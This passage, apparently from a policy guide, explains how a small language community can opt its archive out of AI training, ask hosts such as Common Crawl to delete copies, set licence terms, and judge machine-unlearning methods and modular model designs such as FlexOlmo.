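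Because the file lists crawlers by name, a site can easily leave one out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) studied opt-outs in five European countries. Of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, between 20 and 42 per cent, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers. Between 18 and 53 per cent of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. A site that blocks OpenAI's crawlers but admits CCBot may still end up in OpenAI's training data.

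**A vocabulary for AI.** The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a way to refuse a use rather than a particular crawler. In the September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) define three categories:

- `train-ai` covers using a file to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
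- `ai-use` covers feeding a file into a generative model when the user didn't directly supply it, as when an assistant fetches a web page to answer a question.
- `search` covers applications that mainly direct people to the original, with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but not a generated summary.

A publisher can allow or refuse each one. The archive might publish the line `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y` so that people can still find the archive through a search engine. The same line would also let the search company train models on the archive, if it uses them only for search.

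If a recipient finds conflicting preferences for the same file, the refusal normally takes precedence. This would help a community whose stories also appear on a visiting linguist's website, but only if the recipient sees both preferences and recognises that they concern the same file. The working group hasn't decided whether to keep a provision in the draft that would require developers who comply with training preferences to pass them on with any model they distribute. It also hasn't agreed on the categories, and Keller and Thomson leave recipients free to ignore the preferences.

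None of the three categories covers how a model behaves. A community can refuse training, but it can't allow training on the condition that the model never imitates an elder. The group considered terms about AI output. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the group's March 2026 meeting, reports that the group removed the contested ones from the drafts and that one proposal about output "fell apart under scrutiny".

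The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record publishers complaining again that assistants damage their reputations by mixing up sources, for example in "Frankenstein recipes". Another participant replied that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the bargain behind the open web. That objection is strong against a publisher who wants to control how people discuss a news story, but much weaker against a community that doesn't want an assistant to attribute made-up statements to its elders. However, it is hard to distinguish these requests in a vocabulary meant for the whole web.

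An opt-out in robots.txt applies only to the site that hosts the file. If someone copies a story from the archive to a folklore site, only the folklore site's robots.txt applies to that copy. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can opt out every copy of a work or opt out of every AI system. They also point out that rights holders often don't control the robots.txt file of the site that carries their work.

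The alternative is to attach the refusal to the work itself. One way is to write it into the file's metadata, which stays with the file until someone converts the format or copies out the text. Another is to recognize the work by its content. Developers already remove near-duplicate pages from training sets by turning overlapping runs of words into short numerical fingerprints and looking for pages that share many of them. The company in the archive example could compute fingerprints from the copy it already holds and drop any matching page from its next training set, wherever the page came from. This would catch a story with a few changed words, but not a translation or a retelling.

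### How many sites refuse, and who decides

Lawenda's crawl in October 2026 covered every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (about 1.3 per cent) published an opt-out from AI training. The share ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic.

The Czech company Shoptet, which hosts online shops, added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September 2026. Owners can change the setting, and about 60 per cent of its Czech shops carry the line. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84 per cent, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Czech site owners care five times as much.

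Across the five countries, default settings applied by platforms or hosting companies produced between 15 and 78 per cent of the opt-outs. Hardly any site owners switch on the opt-out when they have to do it themselves. Only 0.19 per cent of live Squarespace sites used its setting, and at most 2.1 per cent of sites served through Cloudflare used Cloudflare's equivalent. Of the files that looked individually written, 43 per cent appeared on inspection to be machine-generated.

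The true refusal rate is probably higher than 1.3 per cent, because Common Crawl rarely records sites that block it. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.30 per cent of the sites that responded opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent on the Slovak list.

A developer therefore can't treat the other 98 or 99 per cent as having agreed. Most have probably never faced the question. An opt-out is also weak evidence of what the owner wants, because the platform may have set it by default, and courts haven't settled whether such a default counts legally as the rightholder's own decision. A community that relies on a hosted website should check what its platform has written on its behalf and state its decision in its own words on the site.

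### Whether crawlers comply

Hutiri and colleagues review studies showing that crawlers comply less often with stricter instructions, that many seldom check robots.txt, and that some impersonate bots that the site allows. Researchers have also found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large training set of images and text. Many of those notices may have been in ordinary language that no crawler was built to read, so the Algonquian project has good reason to repeat its notice in robots.txt.

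Sites can enforce a refusal with logins, paywalls or software that blocks bots. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) warns that these measures treat all machine use alike, so they also shut out research, preservation and accessibility tools. In the archive example, a login for everything would keep out a student as well as a crawler. A login for restricted stories alone would do much less harm, since most outsiders shouldn't be reading them anyway.

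Members of an online community may not control any of these settings. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One, under the pseudonym Sabrina, was a volunteer moderator on a platform whose content trains language models. She knew about the training and disliked it, but she could only accept it or "opt out of the community". She said many of her fellow moderators weren't thinking about the issue at all.

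Sabrina's continued work isn't good evidence of consent, because if she refused, she would lose the community she works for. Twelve interviews can't show how common her situation is, but users are in the same position on any platform that controls its own robots.txt file and sells access to their posts. A platform could fix much of this by letting each forum decide whether its posts may go to AI developers.

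### Asking hosts to delete

A refusal at the source doesn't touch copies that already exist. For those, the community has to write to the hosts.

Common Crawl accepts removal requests, and since September 2025 it has published a registry of every legal opt-out request it receives. Common Crawl (2025) says it wants to alert the many users of its data who don't know about these requests, but the registry doesn't oblige them to act. Because the registry is public, a community should check that an entry won't lead curious readers to its restricted stories.

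An organised request can prompt the removal of a lot of data. The Dutch anti-piracy agency BREIN reported that Common Crawl was removing over 2 million news articles at its request, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. But agreement doesn't guarantee deletion. Common Crawl agreed to remove New York Times articles and confirmed a similar request from Danish publishers, yet The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that material from both was still available, according to Press Gazette. A publishers' trade group later sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. In it, Search Engine Land reports, the group complained that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying, and only later said that cost and delays prevented full removal.

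Common Crawl denies misleading anyone. It says that a small team manages many petabytes of data and that it never called the removal work instantaneous or complete, as PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports. That may well be true, but it means a community shouldn't treat a friendly reply as proof that its stories are gone, and should look for the pages again a few months later.

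Deletion is much easier if the host planned for it. Two research datasets from 2026 show the difference:

| | *HABIT* (2026) | *BabelFake* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Videos of people, for training robots | Real and faked videos, for testing deepfake detectors |
| Access | Anyone can download it | Verified researchers who sign an agreement |
| After a participant withdraws | The developers delete their own copies and published mirrors within 14 business days | The developers delete the recordings and any fakes made from them |
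| Copies that others hold | Nobody can recall them | The developers notify every recipient, who must delete the participant's data |

BabelFake's developers can't physically recall copies of the dataset, but they know who has one and can cite a contract. They also number each release, so later users can tell which version still contained the withdrawn recordings. Developers who release a dataset openly lose this control once it is released, and a promise in the consent form can't restore it.

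Participants in both datasets withdraw as individuals. *A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez et al., 2025) also considers requests from communities, using the example of low-resource language communities, which have little digital text or speech. It proposes a framework for hosts deciding whether to remove data, and a corresponding process for individuals or communities that want it removed. Two of the paper's four authors work at Common Crawl, which handles such requests. More than one host would need to support the proposal, though, because a request to Common Crawl does not affect a copy of C4 on a university server.

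A request should be specific enough for an engineer to carry out. It should list the web addresses and describe the works, so that the host can look for copies elsewhere in its collection. It should name the body that made the decision and include evidence of its authority. The Algonquian letter is a useful model for the scope, since it covered repositories, corpora and backups. The community should also ask the host to notify known recipients, state publicly which version it removed the data from, and confirm the date. Without a public record, people tend to keep using old versions because they don't know the data was withdrawn.

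### Setting terms for future use

A community may still want to share data, because learners need dictionaries and researchers sometimes produce work that the community values. It can choose among several kinds of terms, some of which limit only copying, while others also limit what people do with the copies.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, wrote the *Kaitiakitanga License* for its language tools. Under the licence, the broadcaster keeps guardianship (*kaitiakitanga*) of the tools in its Papa Reo service. It argues that simply opening access would expose Māori to a digital form of colonisation. It calls the licence a work in progress and hopes to make it an example for Indigenous peoples elsewhere.

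The terms for Papa Reo limit copying by prohibiting developers from using it to build collections of Māori text or speech. They also limit conduct by prohibiting its use for surveillance and tracking. Developers use the service over the internet through an API, a connection between two programs, so its operator can cut off a developer who breaks the terms. This makes withdrawal far more effective than it would be for a model that developers can download. But the licence covers only Te Hiku's own tools, so it doesn't bind OpenAI, which may have taken its Māori recordings from somewhere else.

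**Traditional Knowledge labels.** Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous data governance, developed these labels for communities whose material is held by museums, libraries and archives. A community chooses a label, adapts the wording to its own customs and attaches the label to a record. Communities can use the labels to tell readers whom to credit, that a song isn't for sale, that only women should hear it, or that a story belongs to a certain season. The Passamaquoddy have attached labels to the Library of Congress's records of their 1890 recordings.

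Several of these labels are about conduct. With a seasonal label, for example, a community asks people not to tell a story in summer, however they came to know it. But the labels aren't legally binding, and a scraper that copies the text of a story can easily leave the label behind. Even a developer that kept the label would need to build a system that acts on it. Still, a label is clear evidence of what the community wanted, so a company that saw one can't easily claim it thought the story was free for any use.

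Many communities and museums have used licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes standard terms for sharing creative work. These licences are irrevocable. If the archive had used one, the association could stop offering the stories under it, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it on the licence's terms. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) adds that in many cases the licences' conditions don't apply to AI training, and that people often interpret a licence as permission to train.

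In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed a separate tool, CC Signals, to let holders of data collections tell AI developers what they expected in return for using the data. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a draft in which holders could choose up to two of four requirements, one of which was to credit the source. When Creative Commons consulted its community, people said that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power", and it accepted the criticism. By May 2026 it considered credit a requirement rather than a preference, and was designing legally enforceable terms for access to whole collections, which it planned to pilot within the year. Public interest uses would be exempt.

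Requiring an assistant to credit its sources modestly limits its conduct, because it affects what the assistant tells its user. Creative Commons thinks giving credit is feasible now when an assistant fetches a page to answer a question. But credit could make an imitation more harmful, for example if a fake speech by an elder names the archive as its source.

| Terms | Limits on copying | Limits on conduct | Enforcement |
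|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence | No building of Māori collections through the service | No surveillance or tracking | Licence terms and control of access |
| Traditional Knowledge labels | Requests, such as no commercial use | Requests about who may hear or tell something, and when | Goodwill |
| CC Signals | Planned conditions on access to collections | Planned requirement to give credit | Planned legal terms |
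| IETF vocabulary | Refusal of training or AI use | None | Depends on local law and the recipient |

**Permission for some outputs.** Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose going further than any of these tools. Developers would assume that creators have refused unless they say otherwise, and creators could agree to some outputs and not others. Creators would record their conditions, and a software agent would compare the apparent purpose of each user's request with those conditions before the model used the work. A songwriter could permit use in education, for instance, but not in advertising.

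Checking each request would let a community allow language lessons but refuse imitations, a choice it can't make when deciding whether to allow training. It also suits traditional songs that nobody in particular owns, which Hutiri and colleagues discuss as a case where ordinary ownership rules fail. But the developer would have to run the check honestly every time, and users can lie about their purpose. The proposal also doesn't help anyone who objects to the training itself. A community should negotiate for these checks in addition to keeping its data out of training sets.

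### Steps for the archive

The association can do most of this in a few weeks:

1. Search Common Crawl's index and the open training sets, and keep dated copies of what it finds.
2. Block AI crawlers in robots.txt, including CCBot, and move the restricted stories behind a login. This is worth doing on the first day, since Common Crawl collects new pages every month.
3. Write to Common Crawl, the hosts of any derived datasets and any websites that have copied the stories.
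4. Ask the company to leave out every page that closely matches the archive, not just pages from the archive's address, and to delete its stored copy once it has used that copy to find the matches.
5. Offer new recordings only under a signed agreement that names each recipient and requires deletion on request.

The fourth step needs a limit. Some of the outsiders' 60 million tokens come from pages that quote the archive, and removing every such page would also remove histories and criticism that the community has no right to suppress. The company could drop pages that are mostly copied and cut only long quotations from the rest.

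If the company complies, its next assistant will probably be worse at the language, so the member abroad may lose something too. The association could avoid this by licensing its verb tables and everyday conversations for a teaching tool while withholding the stories and the elders' recordings. Someone would then have to read the licence requests, and the association should find the money for that before it announces that licences are available.

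## Removing the data's influence from a trained model

Even if the company does everything the association asks about future use, its current assistant still runs on weights trained on the archive. Engineers call removing data from a model *machine unlearning*, but they use the term for several different things, some of which leave the archive's influence in place.

### What counts as removal

The training set, D, is everything the company trained the model on, here 15 trillion tokens. The *forget set*, F, is the exact list of items whose influence must be removed. Removal in the strict sense means changing the trained model so that it matches one trained on D without F.

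Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define a match in terms of probabilities. Removal is *exact* if the procedure is as likely as retraining to produce any given model. It is *approximate* if the two sets of probabilities differ by no more than a stated tolerance. A common version uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set S of possible models,

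Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and retraining has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model that recites a certain story. The removal procedure then has a chance of between about 9 and 11 per cent. The tolerance limits the difference from retraining, so if a retrained model would probably recite the story, an unlearned one probably will too.

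The definition only works if someone can list everything in F. The archive's own pages are easy to list, but the folklore sites that copied them and the histories that quote them are harder. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of a developer who retrains an image generator without copyrighted pictures of Spiderman and must still decide whether to remove photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. The community could draw F too narrowly and leave copies of its stories in the training data, or too widely and remove other people's work.

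Even exact removal covers only the training that the company repeats. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (2026) describes a method that removes data exactly from a component built on top of a text encoder, a separately trained model that turns text into numbers. The method does not change the encoder, and nobody knows how far the encoder's training data overlapped with the removed data. Similarly, if the company built its assistant on another developer's base model, repeating its own fine-tuning would not remove what the base model had learned from the archive.

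### What retraining would cost

Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token. If the assistant has 100 billion weights, one pass over 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations. An accelerator chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 6.25 million hours, so 10,000 chips would take 26 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $12.5 million. The company would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing.

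The assumed speed is slightly optimistic. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens using 512 chips for three days, or about 3.2 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. At that speed, the company would need nearly 8 million chip-hours.

By the same arithmetic, the company used about six chip-hours to train on the archive's 15 million tokens and would need six million chip-hours to remove their influence exactly.

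No company will retrain a model for one community, but it can collect requests and retrain once for all of them. It will probably train a new model eventually anyway. Leaving the archive out of that training run adds almost nothing to its cost, and the new model fully meets the definition if the company starts from fresh weights and doesn't train on text the old model generated. The community should ask both whether the next model will exclude the archive and when the company will retire the current one.

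### Retraining a part or adjusting the weights

A company can plan ahead so that removal takes less computation. In a method called SISA, it splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove data, it retrains only the model whose part contained the forget set. With 20 equal parts, removing the archive would take about 310,000 chip-hours. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the data and would probably perform worse. If 12 of the parts contained copies of the archive's stories, the company would have to retrain 12 models.

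Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, add that SISA needs a lot of memory and departs from the way developers normally train models. SISA also has to be in place from the start because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, developers cannot make an existing model compatible with such methods.

The methods that need the least computation change the trained model's weights directly. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each next token more likely. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse on the forget set, making the archive's sentences less likely. Ten passes over the archive would take about 60 chip-hours. Other methods add random noise, or combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained data to protect the rest of what the model has learned.

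Researchers have proved that some of these methods produce a model within a set tolerance of one retrained without the data, but the proofs rest on assumptions that large language models don't meet. A company that runs gradient ascent on the archive can report the assistant's test results, but it can't guarantee that the assistant is close to a model retrained without the archive.

| Method | Guarantee | Rough cost for the archive |
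|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | Exact | 6.25 million chip-hours |
| Retrain one of 20 separate parts | Exact, if no other part contains a copy | 310,000 chip-hours |
| Adjust the weights, with a proof | Within a stated tolerance, if the assumptions hold | No practical method for a model this large |
| Adjust the weights, without a proof | None beyond the test results | About 60 chip-hours for ten passes |

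Adjusting the weights can also damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, tried two such methods on single Wikipedia articles. Facts that also appeared in related articles faded about as fast as facts that appeared only in the target article. If the company lowers the probability of the archive's sentences, it may well damage the assistant's grasp of the whole language.

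### A model without the archive can still retell its stories

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. The most important for a community is that removing data from a model doesn't guarantee anything about its outputs. Their example is the image generator CommonCanvas, whose developers left out copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Mickey appeared in its training data only in personal photographs, yet the model can still draw him on request. In the archive example, a model could likewise reproduce a restricted story after the archive is removed if a missionary's memoir containing the story remains in the training data.

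Conversely, suppressing an output doesn't remove the data. If the company used a filter to stop the assistant from telling the story, the archive would still shape how the assistant builds verbs. A filter therefore doesn't fulfil an agreement that calls for removal. The company may even have to keep some of what the community wants gone, because the filter has to recognise the story to block it.

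Bogen and colleagues also warn against equating a model with its outputs, since users supply information too. Someone might give a retrained assistant an elder's address and family name and ask about her health. The assistant could combine these with what it learned about similar people and guess correctly. A system with web access can fetch the archive again. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), notes that search indexes, caches and an assistant's saved memories can also bring information back after a successful change to the weights. The company has to clear these separately.

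Unlearning also can't control how people use a model's outputs. A correct lesson in polite greetings can help a learner, or a fraudster who writes to the community's older members, and no change to the weights will prevent one use while allowing the other. Removing one set of facts can also change the answers to seemingly unrelated questions, and engineers can't fully predict these side effects.

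### Should removal be the goal?

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model match one retrained without the data, and to use other names for training a model to refuse, overwriting a fact or filtering answers. They are also concerned that many papers count a model as having forgotten something if it no longer gives the expected answer, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A retrained model would still get some answers partly right from other sources. A perfect score can therefore be a sign that a company has hidden the archive's influence without removing it.

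A particular concern is *derived capabilities*, skills that a model learned from the data being removed and can use elsewhere. A model trained without permission on someone's worked solutions to maths problems might stop reproducing them but still use what it learned to solve new ones. Similarly, an assistant trained on the archive's stories might have learned to open a story the way an elder does. If an assistant retrained without the archive couldn't do this, then one that still can has kept some of the archive's influence, even if it fails every question about the stories themselves.

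Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue for nearly the opposite. They think the field should judge a model by its outputs, and they make three objections to retraining as the standard:

- A small difference in weights can make a large difference in behaviour, so being close to a retrained model guarantees little.
- A company can forge training records that seem to show it never used the data.
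- A model that really never saw the data can still produce the unwanted output. They got CommonCanvas to draw SpongeBob SquarePants.

One proposal sets two thresholds in place of retraining. The model must succeed on at least 1 − α of ordinary requests and fail on at least β of requests about the forgotten material. With α at 5 per cent and β at 99 per cent, the assistant would answer at least 95 in 100 ordinary questions acceptably and fail to retell a restricted story in at least 99 of 100 attempts.

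A council can understand that promise much more easily than an ε of 0.1. But if people make 100,000 requests for restricted stories, the assistant could still fulfil 1,000 of them. The promise also depends on the test questions resembling real ones, and Alkhatib and colleagues accept that they may not when people deliberately probe for the material. They also accept that output guarantees alone may not satisfy data protection law, which mostly governs how companies use data, and they support separate work on that problem.

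They ask whether people should prefer a model that never trained on someone's data but might reveal private facts about her, or one that did train on her data but is guaranteed not to reveal them. They choose the guarantee. The keepers of restricted stories would probably agree, because they fear an outsider hearing the story. A family that objects to a company profiting from a grandmother's recordings would not, since the company still profits however well its assistant behaves. Output control works well for requests about a model's conduct but poorly for requests to remove data, so the terminology that Yoon and colleagues want would help communities. A company that offers "unlearning" should have to say whether it means removing the data's influence or controlling the model's outputs.

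### Deleted or only hidden

A model may stop giving an answer but still contain the information needed to produce it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers that had to forget one kind of picture, such as birds. Most of the classifiers stopped recognising the pictures but kept the internal features they had used to recognise them. A method that reset some of the model's layers did much better at removing those features.

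One of their methods was retraining from a pretrained model, and the features survived that too, because the model had learned them during pre-training. A company that removes the archive from its fine-tuning data but leaves it in the pre-training data should expect a similar result.

These were image classifiers, and language models may store information differently. However, Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly removed material reappeared after a language model was fine-tuned further or compressed to save memory. Companies routinely do both, so a suppressed story could return without anyone trying to recover it.

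### Rare data is harder to remove

Researchers usually test an unlearning method on random items from the training set. Wei and colleagues suspected that this hides the worst cases, because models tend to memorise unusual items more strongly and a random sample contains few of them.

Researchers fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, on emails from the energy company Enron, in which the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 appears once. They then removed 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data in three ways. In the first, they picked the emails at random. In the second, they used the same emails but had changed the area code in each to the rarest one before training, so any difference from the first result had to come from the area code. In the third, they removed emails that already contained the rarest codes.

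To measure what remained, they used tests that try to tell removed emails from emails the model had never seen. They compared each test's success on the unlearned model with its success on a retrained one. A leakage score of zero means no difference. If a test does no better than chance on the retrained model, a score of 0.2 means that it ranks a removed email above an unseen one 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. These are GPT-2's scores on one of the three tests:

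| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rare area code | Emails with the rarest real codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old behaviour on the forget set only | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Langevin unlearning, which adds noise | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

In most combinations of model, method, test and dataset, leakage was at least 20 per cent higher for the rare data. The rare emails were already more exposed before any removal, and the methods mostly failed to close the gap. With SCRUB, for example, the rarest emails leaked nearly twice as much as the random ones. One exception was gradient ascent on Llama-2, which overshot and, on two of the three tests, distorted the model more for random emails than for rare ones.

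"Minority" in this study means any under-represented data, such as an uncommon area code, and not necessarily data from a minority community. Wei and colleagues also removed data from fine-tuning, where each item has far more influence than in a pre-training set of 15 trillion tokens. Still, a random sample would miss data like an archive in a language with 20,000 speakers, so a company that reports good average results should test the archive separately. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst of the three results.

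### Building a model so that data can leave

Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo so that dataset owners can add their data to a model without handing it over, and can remove it later. FlexOlmo uses a *mixture of experts*, a design in which parts of each layer exist in several versions, called experts, and a *router* selects which ones process each token.

1. The developers train an ordinary model on public data.
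2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert, which starts out identical to the public one. The owner trains only the new expert on its own data and freezes the public expert and the shared layers. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the new experts learn to work with it and therefore with one another.
3. Each owner also produces a routing vector, a list of numbers that starts as an average of its documents' content and tells the router which tokens suit its expert.
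4. The developers place all the experts side by side and stack their routing vectors to form the router. They can tune the router further on public data, but they don't have to.
5. If an owner withdraws, the developers delete its expert and its routing vector.

Shi and colleagues combined a public expert with seven others, trained on data such as news, code and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, the combined model averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

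Dropping an expert takes no further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but could still do it, and its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. The public model, from which they had tried to exclude news articles, scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full combination. An assistant that loses its archive expert might still imitate elders, only slightly less well.

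**Copies in the public data.** The guarantee covers only what the expert learned. Shi and colleagues built their datasets so that none overlapped with the public data or with each other, but a real web crawl would probably include folklore sites that copied the archive's stories. The shared model would learn from those copies before the community's expert existed, so deleting the expert would not remove their influence. The company would have to search the public data for copies before training the shared model, because removing their influence later means retraining that model and then every expert built on it.

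The archive is also very small for this design. Each of the seven owners trained its expert on 50 billion tokens, over 3,000 times the archive's length. The community might have to share an expert with speakers of other small languages. If it then withdrew, removing the expert would remove their contributions too, unless the developers retrained the expert without the archive. Retraining the expert would still take far less computation than retraining the whole assistant.

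### Successors to FlexOlmo

Several 2026 papers build on this idea. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's routing vector reveals the average of an owner's private data, and blends in public data to obscure that average.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extend the use of separate experts to the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Freezing the shared layers worked badly at this stage. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with these layers frozen and 46.4 when some of them could change. The researchers therefore let each expert's training alter shared layers, and average the different versions when they combine the experts. They aimed to make models easier to update, and don't claim that data can be removed this way. Deleting an expert would leave its contribution to the averaged layers in place. Developers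 who had kept each version could fix this by averaging again without the withdrawn one and retraining the router.

Ghosal and colleagues can separate much smaller sources. In each layer of their model, NULLs, a group of shared units is active for every text, and each source also gets its own small selection of units from a larger pool. In their main experiment, the sources were about 6 million Wikipedia articles, and each article used 100 of the 8,000 units in the pool. Every article changes the shared units, which interferes with storing facts there that appear in only one article. Those facts tend to be stored in the article's own selection, where there is much less interference, while facts that many articles repeat are stored in the shared units.

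To remove an article, the developers switch off its selection. The model then did about as badly as one retrained without the article on facts that only that article had supplied, but it kept facts that other articles shared or implied. If the archive were removed this way, the model would lose a story that nobody else had published but keep one that a missionary had retold. A model retrained without the archive should do the same, but this would disappoint keepers who want the missionary's version gone too.

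The model had only a billion weights. Before training, developers must also decide what counts as a source, so a community whose data the company had grouped with miscellaneous web pages couldn't withdraw separately. Ghosal and colleagues haven't yet worked out how to fine-tune such a model into an assistant without mixing the sources again. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a separate memory from which developers can delete entries, and also offers test results without a formal guarantee.

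### Weights that are already public

If the company has published the assistant's weights, none of these methods changes the copies people have already downloaded, as with Meta's speech models. Some may have fine-tuned their copies and published the results under other names. Anyone who downloaded a model like FlexOlmo before the community withdrew also still has the community's expert.

The company can take down the old files, publish a replacement and tell the users it knows about. Xu and colleagues caution that an outside party's acknowledgement of a request isn't proof that it removed anything. A developer that expects withdrawals could publish only the shared part of a model and keep the communities' experts on its own servers, where it could switch off an expert when a community asked.

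### What remains when the archive is gone

Even if the company retrains perfectly, the outsiders' 60 million tokens about the community stay in the training set. The community's own share of the text about it therefore depends on what it puts in the forget set. The second row assumes that restricted stories and elders' recordings make up 5 million of the archive's 15 million tokens.

| Forget set | Community's own tokens left | Outsiders' tokens left | Community's share |
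|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 million | 60 million | 20% |
| Restricted stories and elders' recordings | 10 million | 60 million | 14% |
| The whole archive | 0 | 60 million | 0% |
| Everything by or about the community | 0 | 0 | Nothing left to share |

With the whole archive gone, the assistant would learn about the community's ceremonies only from visitors' descriptions, and about its language only from what those visitors quoted. It would probably answer questions just as often, but its answers would be worse. Alkhatib and colleagues report that when they retrained an image classifier without certain pictures, its accuracy on those pictures fell from 84 to 33 per cent. A classifier has to choose a label for every picture, so it gave more wrong answers. An assistant can say that it doesn't know, but developers can't count on it to do so.

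The option in the last row of the table would not fix this, even if the community had a right to remove other people's work, because an assistant with no information about the community might make some up.

If the community mainly wants to protect restricted stories and the elders' voices, it should list only those items in the forget set, so that the model keeps what it learned from the community's dictionary, everyday conversations and own account of its history. The member abroad would keep most of her language lessons, and the student would still read something the community wrote about itself. If the community objects to the company using its work at all, it can ask for the whole archive to be removed, but the assistant will probably describe the community less accurately afterwards.

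## Changing how the model behaves toward the community

Removing the archive could take the company months, and the model might still imitate elders afterwards. The company could stop most of these imitations within a day by adding a sentence to the instructions that accompany every conversation. A community that cares mainly about how the model behaves should therefore ask the company to change that behaviour directly. The request has to describe the behaviour precisely enough for an engineer to recognise it. It should also name the part of the system to change, because changes to some parts are much easier to reverse than changes to others.

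### What developers' published rules offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the "chain of command" at the centre of its document, the Model Spec. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. When they conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Communities aren't on that list, so unless a community builds its own product on the model, it has to persuade OpenAI or another developer to instruct the model on how to behave toward it.

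Developers and users can override the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules. OpenAI keeps hard rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command, so it is unlikely to add one about the elders of a community of 20,000. The community could get a default more easily, but a user could override it by explicitly asking for an elder's voice, the request the community wants the assistant to refuse.

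Some existing rules might help. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the Spec's February 2025 version, which include instructions to respect creators' rights, protect people's privacy and avoid hateful content directed at protected groups. These cover a cloned voice or a slur, but none comfortably covers a respectful retelling of a restricted story.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Outsiders, including communities, can send feedback but have no part in the approval. OpenAI also accepts that its models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation in real use. Training is especially likely to miss questions about a small community because they are rare.

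*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it has a central role in their training. In a passage on pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to take objectors' perspectives seriously and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. A council could cite this passage, but Anthropic would decide what the passage requires. The company has also held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*.

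A community will probably get further by asking a company to change a product than by asking for a general rule for every model. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so a company can block imitations of elders in its own app without writing such a rule.

### Speaking as the community

A request to "respect our elders" is too vague for an engineer to carry out. A usable one would ask the assistant not to write or speak in the first person as an elder of the community, living or dead. It would also list what the assistant may still do, such as quote published interviews, write obvious parody or help a woman draft a eulogy for her grandmother.

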